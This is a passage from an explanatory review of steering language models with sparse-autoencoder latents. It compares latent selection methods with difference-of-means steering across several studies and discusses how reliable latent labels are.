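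Mutual information was about as good as correlation for choosing the set. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found it about as good as the difference of means for choosing neurons. Whether steering with such a set works better than steering with a difference of means seems to depend on the model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-7B, latents chosen by mutual information successfully changed sentiment 65.6% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a difference of means, and also did better on the other two tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other on all three tasks.

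One latent can be enough if it closely matches the goal. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) steered models to write in a particular language. It looked for latents that fire on every sentence in that language but not consistently on random tokens, and usually found fewer than five. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest of these produced most of the effect, and adding the others helped only modestly. Across three models, the method averaged 21.8 on a combined measure of using the right language and translating well, just ahead of steering with a difference of means at 20.5. Naming the language in the prompt scored 30.8. In a second task, the model read an English passage and had to answer questions about it in another language. When the prompt named the language, the model almost always answered in English anyway, and steering did better.

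Other goals have no such latent. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, argues for using a single latent because many of the most active ones respond to punctuation and other irrelevant patterns. But when Xie steered Gemma-2-9B to produce JSON, a structured data format, using a difference of means worked 97.6% of the time, while using each of three latents with JSON-related labels worked 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time.

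### What happens to the labels

In the safety experiment, DESSIRT selected ten latents, and Morise read the passages on which each fired most strongly. Four responded to dangerous content or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal, such as "I cannot provide a". The other six fired on general conversational phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so someone choosing latents by label would probably have left them out. On 100 jailbreak prompts, the edit using all ten latents achieved the highest overall safety score of the methods tested.

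He, Jin and colleagues' sentiment vector is similarly mixed. The latent with the largest weight has a fitting label, "Negative sentiments towards characters in movies", and the vector subtracts it. But the ten latents with the largest weights also include some labelled as legal injunctions and as punctuation. These labels may be wrong, or the latents may correlate with film reviews for some other reason. A latent may also have a large weight because it corrects a side effect of the others, in which case even an accurate label wouldn't explain its role.

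Choosing latents by a statistic can have this effect even when steering with only one. When Xie wanted text in lower case only, the selection method found two latents whose labels were about topics such as audio and punctuation. Steering with either one succeeded more than 91% of the time, compared with 80% for a direct instruction.

People also can't reliably explain a finished steering vector by running it through an SAE. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that this can mislead, and describes earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which only some of the latents seemed relevant. Removing the others sometimes improved steering, so the labels were still somewhat useful.

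Labels can also help people test what a set of latents does. Cho and colleagues suspected that their MMLU gains came from better-formatted answers, since many of the selected latents had labels about punctuation or code. When they removed all of these, the remaining 14 of the 25 latents kept 89% of the improvement. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the smaller set did slightly better than the full one. The same test would be much harder to run on a difference of means, which has no labelled parts to remove.
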